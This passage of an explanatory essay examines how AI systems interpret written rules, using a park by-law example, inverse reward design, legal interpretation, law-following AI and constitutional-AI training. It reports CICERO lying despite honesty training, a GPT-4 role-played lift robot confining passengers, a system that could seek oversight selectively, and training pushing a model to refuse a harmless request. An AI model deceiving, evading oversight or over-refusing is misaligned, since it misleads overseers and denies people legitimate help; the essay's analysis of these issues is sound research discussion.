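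Here $w$ is a candidate for the true weights, and the prior $P(w)$ is the probability the robot gave that candidate before it saw the written reward. $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that the written reward would produce in Alice's imagined world. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all the rewards she could have written, recomputing $\tilde\phi$ for each. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ stops a candidate from gaining probability merely because it rates all behaviour highly.

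No path in Alice's imagined world crosses lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward she writes, and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. Her reward is equally likely whether she hates lava or loves it, so the robot's beliefs about lava do not change. Raising $\beta$, which means trusting her more, makes the robot surer about grass and dirt, but no value of $\beta$ changes its beliefs about lava.

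Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled candidate weights from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst-case result across them. It ran into lava much less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had to reason about behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about it. A gate system could have similar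 trouble if it sorted every arrival into "vehicle" or "pedestrian" before considering why the council had made the rule.

The researchers compare their method to how people understand each other in conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Just as listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, a robot that uses inverse reward design considers what other rewards Alice could have written.

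A system can also combine evidence from several texts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as observations of one true objective. A town's rules for its playground, its cemetery and its market square might together show what the council was worried about when it banned vehicles from the park.

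### The park rule in numbers

Suppose the council minutes have gone missing, so the gate system has to work out for itself why the town banned vehicles. It considers two readings:

- **Reading A:** the drafters wanted safety and clean air. Admitting the woman on the electric cargo bike would then be good, and the system values it at +10.
- **Reading B:** the drafters wanted no wheeled traffic at all. Admitting her would then be bad, at −10.

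From what it knows about towns and parks, the system gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that when the council wrote the rule, the only things on wheels that anyone tried to bring into the park were cars and motorcycles. Drafters with either aim would then have written "No vehicles in the park". The likelihood of the text is the same under both readings, so it cancels out. If we call it $L$:

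$$P(A \mid \text{text}) = \frac{0.8\,L}{0.8\,L + 0.2\,L} = 0.8$$

The sign doesn't change the odds. It would if drafters who wanted no wheels were less likely to write "No vehicles" than drafters who wanted safety and clean air. If they were half as likely, the probability of A would rise to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

The system can now compare its options. Asking someone who knows the answer costs 0.5, for the trouble and the wait.

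| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Admit | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) | 6 |
| Ask, then admit her only if A is right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.5 | 7.5 |

A system that follows the literal text refuses and gets a payoff of 0. Acting on the more likely reading is much better, but asking which reading is intended is better still, because it avoids the one-in-five chance of a bad mistake. Asking would remain the best option as long as it reduced the payoff by less than 2.

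If the system couldn't ask, the result would depend on how it handled risk. The robot in the lava experiment planned for the worst case. At the gate, the worst case is −10 for admitting the bike and 0 for refusing it, so an equally cautious system would turn the woman away, just as a literal one would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the method well.

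### Whose will the system serves

In the equations, the system tries to infer what the designer wanted. Other accounts of serving a value replace the designer with someone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Under direct specification, the developers write down the values or rules the system should follow. The system then serves whoever wrote the list, including any mistakes they made. *Indirect normativity*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the alternative as an approach in which the developers refer to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. Bostrom argues that we may not know what we want, what is good for us or what is right, so it makes sense to leave some of the work of finding out to a system that is better at thinking. The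 system then serves an idealised version of somebody, although the developers still choose who that is and what counts as ideal.

The best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is older than Bostrom's book. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. Handing him box A would be doing what he said without helping him.

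Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the volition of humankind as a whole. This is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish to be, and it counts only where our wishes agree. He measured the difficulty of working this out in three ways. Spread is how unpredictable the answer is, muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are today. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond that is actually in box B, the distance is short, because he would agree to box B as soon as he was told. Distance is greatest when he would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

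Coherent extrapolated volition serves everyone, including people who had no part in writing the specification. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so it isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system was to leave the problem open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

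Nobody knows how to compute this, and Yudkowsky presented his definition as poetry rather than as a procedure. He also thought that human helpers should not go beyond what their friends would readily accept, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to run each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not think a superintelligence should be bound by the same limit, but his advice to humans seems a sensible standard for a park gate. The council would probably agree to admit a cargo bike once someone explained what it was, but it might need much more persuasion to accept that a wiser council would abolish the park.

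*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six targets that a developer could choose, mostly for the case of one person directing one system. The table applies them to the gate, with the council in that person's role.

| Target | What the gate system does | Whose will it serves | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Bars whatever the by-law defines as a vehicle | The council's, as far as its words express it | Literal obedience can defeat the point, as when King Midas turned his food to gold |
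| Expressed intentions | Bars what the council meant to bar | The council's, as it meant its words | People can intend harmful or misinformed things |
| Revealed preferences | Admits the kinds of visitor that the council's warden has been letting in | The council's, as its conduct shows it | Many different aims can explain the same conduct, and people often choose badly |
| Informed preferences | Does what the council would want if it were rational and understood cargo bikes | That of a better-informed council | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
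| Interests or well-being | Does what is objectively best for the council or the town it represents | Nobody's directly, since people may not want what is good for them | Something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society | That of whoever chooses the standards | People disagree about values and about who has the right to choose them |

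Developers have relied heavily on preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes systems that give users whatever their clicks suggest they want, and reports an emerging consensus that this isn't good enough. One reason is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to having very little. A system that learned from such a person's choices would infer that she didn't want any more.

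Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that combine several of the targets. For example, a system might follow people's instructions unless doing so would harm someone else. He thinks developers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, and that they don't need to discover the true moral theory first. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the related point that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. The council is the gate's operator, but the gate also affects the cyclists, couriers and people strolling in the park.

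*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. It suggests defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria, but the definition doesn't settle whose criteria should count when the woman with the children and the man on the bench disagree.

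### How the inference can go wrong

A system that serves a value can be mistaken about it in ways that a literal system can't. To begin with, the answer depends on the prior. In the park example, the sign says the same thing throughout and only the system's starting belief changes:

| Prior probability of reading A | Admit | Ask | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 0 | Admit |
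| 0.80 | 6 | 7.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.40 | −2 | 3.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.03 | −9.4 | −0.2 | 0 | Refuse |

Two systems with different priors could therefore apply the same by-law, make no errors in reasoning, and still treat the same woman differently. Even if she read the by-law before leaving home, she would have no way to find out which prior a system used.

The prior also has to include the correct reading, because a reading that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. For example, the drafters may have been worried about frightening the horses on the bridle path, a purpose the system never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it.

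The likelihood also assumes that drafters chose their words because they thought good results would follow if the system acted on them. That is reasonable for an engineer testing a robot, but less so for legislators who keep a law on the books as a statement, as Connecticut's seem to have done with its law on contraceptives. A system that assumed they wanted compliance would draw the wrong conclusion from their words, however carefully it calculated. The same is true of drafters who overstate a rule because they expect officials to be lenient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used one simple model of designers' errors and left systematic errors to future work.

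A correct inference may still serve the wrong people. Suppose the minutes prove that reading B was right because the council at the time objected to wheels, but most of today's residents are happy for parents to bring children in by cargo bike. A system using inverse reward design would then refuse the woman with complete confidence, following the wishes of councillors who may no longer be alive. If it inferred the wishes of the present public instead, it would let her in but override a by-law that nobody has repealed. The mathematics works equally well for either target. Courts have faced the same choice, and their canons of interpretation are partly a way of managing it. Finding out what the public accepts is a separate measurement problem.

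Asking can correct many of these mistakes, but only if the system keeps doing it. With the values in the park example, asking is better than admitting when the probability of reading A is below 0.95. Above that, the expected benefit of an answer is less than the 0.5 that asking subtracts, so the system stops asking. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if it assigns reading A a probability of 0.97 in cases where A is correct only 80% of the time, it will admit every bike without asking and average 6 per case, when asking would have averaged 7.5. It also gets no answers that might reveal its overconfidence.

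Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for keeping people involved. They extended their model so that a person can change the robot's objective at regular intervals or switch it off. In the worst case this gains nothing, because the robot wrecks one attribute for a tiny improvement in another and is best switched off immediately. The result is better if the robot reduces one attribute only as far as it must to increase another. The person can then be sure of an improvement at each step, provided that the objective always names the attributes she currently cares about most and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time she takes to react. A council that reviews its gate once a year would probably react too slowly to meet the second condition.

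Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign of how well its aims match ours. A system that shares our aims loses little when we overrule it, while one that doesn't loses more. But they point out that the number of questions alone would be a poor guide. A system with different aims could ask often where it expected to agree with us and act without asking elsewhere.

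## Legal interpretation as a method for AI systems

Judges face much the same problem as the robot in the lava experiment. They must apply a text to a case that its drafters may never have imagined, and they usually can't ask the drafters what they meant. Courts have developed methods for interpreting the text in such cases, and several legal scholars now propose giving those methods to AI systems.

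### How judges read a statute

Textualist judges ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words of a law, and do not speculate about what the legislature hoped to achieve. Purposivist judges ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve and prefer the reading that solves it. The two schools often reach the same result, since legislators usually choose words that suit their aims.

Judges of both schools use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. *Reading Law* (2012), by the textualist U.S. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, is a well-known collection. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* adapts several of its canons for AI models, including these:

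- **Ordinary meaning:** words have their everyday sense unless the context points to a technical one.
- **Negative implication:** if a text lists some things, the drafters meant to leave out the rest.
- **Surplusage:** every word should have some effect, so a reading that makes a phrase pointless is probably wrong.
- **Presumption against ineffectiveness:** among the readings that the words permit, the judge should favour one that furthers the purpose.

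The last canon gives purpose a role even in a textualist's handbook, as long as the words leave room for it.

Courts can also decline to apply a text as written. Under the absurdity doctrine, a judge may disregard or modify a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse, but not if the result would be merely harsh or unwise. The void-for-vagueness doctrine lets judges strike down a law, usually a criminal one, that is too unclear to guide people's conduct or to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

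### One by-law, two methods

Suppose the town replaces its park sign with a by-law of two sentences:

> No person may bring a vehicle into the park. This does not apply to wheelchairs or to vehicles used for maintaining the park.

The council minutes record, as before, that the ban followed an accident in which a van hit a child.

Dictionaries and usage data disagreed about whether a cargo bike is a vehicle, but a textualist can also use the second sentence. The council had no need to exempt wheelchairs unless "vehicle" covered them, so it was apparently using the word for more than cars. On that reading, the cargo bike is a vehicle too. The council listed only two exemptions, so by negative implication the bike doesn't get one. A purposivist would instead take the wheelchair exemption as evidence that the council was worried about fast, heavy traffic and had no objection to wheels as such.

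| Arrival | Textualist | Purposivist |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo bike at walking pace | Refuses it, because "vehicle" is a broad word here and the bike has no exemption | Admits it, because it endangers nobody |
| Gardener's truck at high speed | Admits it, because it is there to maintain the park | Admits it only if it slows down |
| Ambulance answering a call | Refuses it on the words, but can admit it under the absurdity doctrine | Admits it, because the ban is there to protect people |
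| Galloping horse | Admits it, because a horse is not a vehicle | Probably admits it, because no reading of "vehicle" includes a horse |

If a wheelchair is a vehicle, as the textualist argues, then a pram presumably is too, and the by-law does not exempt prams. She can avoid this problem by appealing to ordinary meaning, since hardly anyone would call a pram a vehicle, but that weakens her case against the bike. The canons of surplusage and ordinary meaning therefore favour opposite answers, and the by-law does not rank them, so an AI system given both would still have to choose between them.

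The horse example shows a limit on purposivism. To punish the rider, the judge would have to add words to the by-law, and the rider had no warning that horses were forbidden. A robot that served the council's aims in the formal models' sense might block the horse anyway.

### Rules and standards

Some of the trouble arises because the by-law "No vehicles in the park" is a rule, which settles in advance what people may not do. A standard, such as "Nobody may endanger others in the park", leaves someone to judge each case. Even a literal reader of that standard has to think about danger, because danger is part of its wording. But under a standard, the woman on the cargo bike can't be sure before she leaves home whether the warden will let her in.

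Nay, who described the retirement adviser that kept finding bad ways to meet its goals, recommends legal standards as a solution. His main example is the duty of a fiduciary, a person who must act in someone else's interests. Telling the adviser to act as a fiduciary covers the plane crash without mentioning it. Courts have also issued many decisions about what a fiduciary may do, while a new instruction has no such record. Nay hopes the system will learn the spirit of the instruction from those decisions and apply it to situations nobody specified.

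In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) makes a similar case for "reasonableness", which courts read into contracts whether or not the parties wrote it down. A reasonable mover goes round the vase, so a robot held to that standard would have to do so too. Reasonableness depends heavily on custom, but Boeglin stresses that it isn't the same as common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found it unreasonable to send out a tugboat without a radio, even though radios were not yet widespread in the industry.

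An AI system that learned about tugboats by watching their owners would have learned to operate without a radio. Learning from the court decision would correct that norm, much as the Supreme Court corrected the practice of Washington's restaurants. The decision may be a good standard, but it records what a few judges thought the owners should have done, not what the public accepts.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

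Standards help an AI system interpret what it is asked to do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues address what it should refuse. They argue that the law should require developers to build agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They are concerned with agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and fear that a government could staff itself with "AI henchmen" that carry out unlawful orders some human officials would refuse.

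O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to comply rigorously in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, which meant settling on an interpretation in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can work with the laws as written. An agent could look up the relevant statute, keep track of amendments and consult a lawyer in a hard case. This removes the need to anticipate every dispute, but the agent, or its lawyer, must then choose an interpretation each time.

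Boeglin reproduces a procedure for doubtful cases that O'Keefe sketched in 2022. If an action is clearly illegal, the system doesn't do it. If the action may be illegal, the system gives all the relevant information to a human or AI "Counselor", asks what the legal consequences are likely to be, and weighs them against the benefit to the person it serves. The 2025 article modifies these early ideas.

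The weighing step could make a robot's obedience depend on how strictly the town enforces the by-law, even if the by-law's text and purpose stay the same. Suppose it is unclear whether the by-law covers delivery robots, and a robot gains 10 by crossing the park but risks a fine of 50. If the Counselor puts the chance of a fine at one in ten, the expected fine is 5 and the robot crosses. If the town hires more wardens and the chance rises to one in two, the expected fine is 25 and the robot goes round.

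Kolt and colleagues, including Boeglin and O'Keefe, use the term "legal alignment" for a wider programme of research that draws on legal rules, principles and methods of interpretation to guide AI behaviour. A developer could therefore borrow the way judges read a text without making the system obey any particular statute. Boeglin compares this use of law to a coach, who shows players how to play, and law as a limit on AI to an umpire, who calls fouls.

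Nicholas Caputo, another of those co-authors, relates alignment to jurisprudence, the theory of law, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), which Boeglin recommends. On this comparison, deciding how an AI system should read its principles raises old arguments again about how judges should read statutes, including the one between Hart and Fuller. Boeglin gives the example of Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Hercules decides cases by finding the moral principles that explain the law as a whole and show it in its best light. An AI system might one day have Hercules's patience, but legal philosophers still disagree about whether his method is right.

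### Reading what a person wants

Boeglin divides the alignment problem into four parts: keeping a system under control, deciding whose aims it should serve, working out those aims from what people say and do, and giving it a sense of ethics. The third part, which he calls "divination", is where the literal meaning of what people say can differ from what they intend.

In his main example, a user asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The hotel is charging $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 motor race is that day. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. The user may want the expensive room if she is going to the race, but otherwise she would probably rather save the money and avoid the crowds.

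Legal interpretation depends on the relationship between the two sides. In contract law, a party should give the other's words their generally accepted meaning in context. The main purpose of the agreement, if clear, carries great weight, as does any way of carrying out the agreement that the other side has accepted without objection. An agent, who acts on another person's behalf, follows much the same rules but has more latitude when the goal is broad. She can't override clear instructions just because she thinks she knows better.

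Boeglin concludes that an AI assistant should generally follow the plain meaning of the instructions and their context rather than its guess about the user's revealed preferences or best interests. He makes an exception for people whose capacity to decide is impaired. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after telling a Character.AI chatbot that he was considering suicide. The chatbot had stayed in character and never directed him to help. Boeglin thinks a human fiduciary would probably have had a duty to stop playing the character.

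The law also says that if an agent should realise her instructions could mean two different things, she ordinarily has no authority to act until she has found out which one her principal meant. The gate system in the earlier calculation stopped asking once its confidence exceeded 95%, even when that confidence was misplaced. The legal test is stricter in one way, because it depends on what the agent should have realised rather than how sure she felt.

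### Gaps in the law and bad laws

One objection is that the law leaves most choices open. It forbids an AI assistant from blackmailing a hotelier to get a cheaper room, but it doesn't determine which of two hotels to book. Boeglin replies that most AI systems will work for somebody, so they can leave such choices to that person. He would worry more about systems that acted independently.

He also suggests looking in the law for guidance that goes beyond what it prohibits. Some legal philosophers distinguish conduct rules, which guide the public, from decision rules, which tell officials when to act. If the law allows shops to sell alcohol to anyone 18 or over, the age limit gives the authorities a clear line to enforce, but hardly anyone thinks that turning 18 makes drinking wise. A system that looked for the conduct rule might advise an 18-year-old to be careful even though the purchase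 is legal. This purposive reading goes further than most judges would, and it gives up some of the predictability that makes law attractive as a guide.

Boeglin also looks for positive values in public spending. He suggests that an AI system might infer that society cares more about subsidising local sports teams than graffiti collectives. Such spending seems weak evidence of what the public values, since a stadium subsidy may only show that the team's owners lobbied successfully.

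A more serious objection is that some laws are unjust. Boeglin answers that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, and he sees no reason to hold AI to different rules from the ones we impose on ourselves. He adds that any alternative code of conduct would have a weaker claim to legitimacy, because in a democracy people with competing values use the law to settle which values will bind everybody.

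People do not follow all the rules they set for themselves, as Connecticut's ban on contraceptives showed. An AI system that obeyed every statute would be following different rules from the people around it, even though the written law was the same for both.

Boeglin partly accepts this when he responds to the complaint that obeying every law would paralyse a system. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and nobody could comply with all of them. He says a system could be "rule-guided" without being "rule-governed", terms he takes from the legal scholar Henry Prakken. It could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and that officials regularly enforce.

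This has the same drawback as learning from practice. It would set aside South Carolina's pinball law, but also Washington's neglected ban on racial discrimination in restaurants. And it would not protect against an unjust law that officials enforce enthusiastically.

### Laws written for people

Existing laws impose duties on human beings, even when they regulate companies or protect animals. An AI agent therefore can't commit a crime, so O'Keefe and colleagues have to define its duties by asking what would be illegal if a human did it. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, which they admit would be a significant change.

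Some legal rules made for humans may not suit AI systems. Human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because they may be tempted to enrich themselves, but an AI system might have no such desire. Boeglin replies that the system's developer might have that desire and could build a hidden preference into the system, so the rule would still be useful. He accepts that other legal concepts could fit AI badly.

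Old laws also leave open what sort of thing an AI system is, and Boeglin describes two possible treatments. A court that compared a delivery robot to a human courier would emphasise its loyalty to the customer, while a court that compared it to a dangerous machine would emphasise the safety of everyone in the park. The choice of comparison affects the outcome before anyone has begun to interpret the by-law.

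### Knowing the law and keeping it

A system could also learn the law well and still not follow it. Boeglin makes a good case that a system could learn it. Courts have published a vast number of decisions that apply legal texts to particular facts, and lawyers agree more about what is legal than people in general do about what is ethical. He cites as a sign of this agreement that U.S. appeals courts affirm over 90% of district court decisions, but the figure probably overstates how much judges agree, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge.

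Some judges already find the models useful. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Boeglin also cites scholars who doubt that models are consistent enough for legal work.

Motivating an AI agent to obey the law is the harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to the law to be one of an agent's "basic drives", and they warn that agents may not have it by default. Boeglin gives the example of CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but it broke agreements and lied on its way to winning. He suspects that the reward for winning outweighed the honesty training.

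He suggests borrowing two remedies from the civil courts. Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up whatever he gained, so a developer could give the system no reward for a game that it won by lying. Punitive damages leave the wrongdoer worse off than if he had behaved, and a developer could do the same with a negative reward. Both remedies require someone to notice the lie, so if the developer catches only clumsy lies, the training will still reward a system for lying well.

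### Measuring disagreement between models

Even a system that tries to follow its rules has to decide what they mean, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* examines how much such interpretations vary. Its opening example is a conversation in which GPT-4 plays a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. Sixteen hours later in the story, the doors were still closed and one of the couple was crying. GPT-4 had considered whether imprisonment was itself a harm, but judged the virus worse.

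A court that read a law this way would have to consider precedent and could face an appeal. The researchers point out that methods for training models on written principles have no comparable checks. They tested two possible substitutes: telling a model how to interpret a rule, and rewriting the rule.

They adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023, and took real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judged whether each response complied with a rule, answering yes or no. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

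$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $s$ is a conversation and $P(y)$ is the share of judges who answered $y$. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, 94% of the time, about a rule that every response must clearly acknowledge people's right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed 21% of the time about a rule on respecting freedom of thought and religion.

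The wording of the equality rule may explain much of this. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe doesn't recognise a right to equal treatment, so it breaks the rule on a literal reading, although nobody would object to it. The researchers note that such training doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation.

### Telling the models how to interpret

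The researchers next took the five rules that produced the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. They gave the models one of 12 interpretive instructions. The "Narrow" instruction is based on textualism, the "Broad" one is based on purposivism, and the other ten come from individual canons. The table gives the average entropy.

| Rule, in short | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
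|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (Broad, tied with harmonisation) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonisation) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplusage) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |

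Harmonisation means reading the parts of a text so that they are compatible. The best instruction for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since a developer would have to know in advance which instruction suited which rule. Neither textualism nor purposivism was consistently better. Telling the models to read narrowly hardly affected disagreement about the equality rule, and telling them to read broadly did not reduce disagreement about the rule on human control.

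Some instructions also led the models to disagree on cases where they had previously agreed. The researchers compared the average increase in disagreement in those cases with the average reduction in the others. For the rule about humanity's benefit, the reduction was larger than the increase only under the surplusage instruction.

The "Broad" instruction tells the model to serve a rule's purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. In the canon behind it, Scalia and Garner favour the purpose only among readings that the text permits. A court-trained purposivist might therefore have agreed with the textualist more often.

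### Rewriting the rules

For the second test, one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged each response under 12 different interpretive instructions. The researchers chose the five rules on which its answers varied most and trained a smaller model to reword them. Agreement among the 12 judgments made up 80% of the smaller model's reward, and closeness to the original wording made up the other 20%. The table shows the best revisions and their entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

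| Original: "Your response must..." | Revised: "Your response must..." | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
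| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%, far more than with the interpretive instructions, though the two tests used different rules and judges. The first three revisions each seem to work by turning a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. The soup recipe fails a strict reading of the original rule because it does not oppose torture, but it passes the revised rule on any reading because it does not promote torture either.

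The revised rule is clearer partly because it requires less. A model that politely changed the subject when a user praised torture would comply with the new wording but arguably not with the old. The researchers asked seven people whether each of the five revisions had substantially changed the meaning, and in every case a majority thought it had not. But people comparing two sentences may overlook a difference that matters only in an unusual conversation.

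The researchers also prompted the smaller model for revisions without training it or rewarding it for staying close to the original. A majority of the seven people accepted only one of those five revisions. The revised rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity required every response to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers from any school of interpretation could probably agree on whether a response contains a song, but the revised rule no longer serves its original purpose.

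## How written principles become a model's behaviour

The wording of a rule affects a model only through training. Developers have to turn the rule into requests, answers and judgments of those answers, and a literal reading can enter at each step.

Suppose the gate system's developer has written the principle "Respect the law". The woman on the cargo bike then arrives, and her case did not appear in the training.

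### Drafting the principle and choosing the cases

Anthropic published the first constitution for its model Claude in May 2023. It contained instructions meant to prevent harmful or unhelpful output, but Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The new constitution is 84 pages long and is written mainly for Claude (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). It discusses the reasons for Anthropic's values in an attempt to instil them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although a few hard constraints remain,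 such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons.

Giving the reason for a principle can make its intended reading more likely. The original park sign gave the gate system no information about the rule's purpose. "No vehicles in the park, because a van hit a child" favours the safety reading, because someone who simply objected to wheels would be unlikely to write it. A very literal reader could still misread the reason and conclude that the sign applies only to vans.

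Drafters can also ask outsiders how they understand the text. The Decoder reports that Anthropic asked for comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its own document with the views of more than 1,000 people.

The developer next needs training cases. For "Respect the law", the obvious ones are requests for help with burglary or a forged prescription. Refusing these requests fits both the letter and the purpose of the law, so a model could learn either standard from them and pass every such test. Distinguishing the two standards requires cases like the memorial truck and the galloping horse, such as a teenager in South Carolina who wants to know where to play pinball, or a landlord who has found a legal way to freeze his tenants out.

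The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar complaint about the examples in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. For many of the new examples, several principles would each lead to the same answer, so neither a model nor a human reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in a hard case.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, as a way to train a model on written principles with far fewer human verdicts. In its original form, the method has two stages:

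1. The model answers a provocative request. The developer shows it a principle, asks it to criticise its answer in the light of that principle, and has it write a better one. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request. A judge, which is also a language model, reads a principle and picks the answer that fits it better. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores.

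In Anthropic's first experiments, the AI judge assessed only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness. Anthropic began training Claude this way in 2023. In its announcement of the new constitution, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic says its approach has since evolved significantly and that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Azar mentions two uses of the constitution, producing synthetic training data and ranking responses, which correspond roughly to the two stages above.

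At the first stage, the developer's question can lead the model to read a rule literally. Suppose the model has told the woman to ride in slowly by the north gate. If the developer asks in what ways this answer encourages illegal activity, the model is led to look for a fault and finds one under the by-law. It would then rewrite a sensible answer as a refusal. If the developer had instead asked whether the answer would trouble a reasonable resident, the model might have left it unchanged.

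In the second stage, the judge can only consider what the principle covers. A judge told to choose the more law-abiding of two answers will choose the refusal, because turning the woman away breaks no by-law. It will count the inconvenience to her and her children only if that principle, or another the developer uses, mentions helpfulness.

### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

Training can also exaggerate the judge's reading. The usual formula for a preference model relates the scores of two answers to how often the judge prefers one of them:

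$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the judge prefers refusing the cargo bike to admitting it in 70% of comparisons. The refusal's score must then be higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Developers typically reward the model for high scores and penalise it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result is:

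$$\text{new odds of refusing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{admit}})/\lambda}$$

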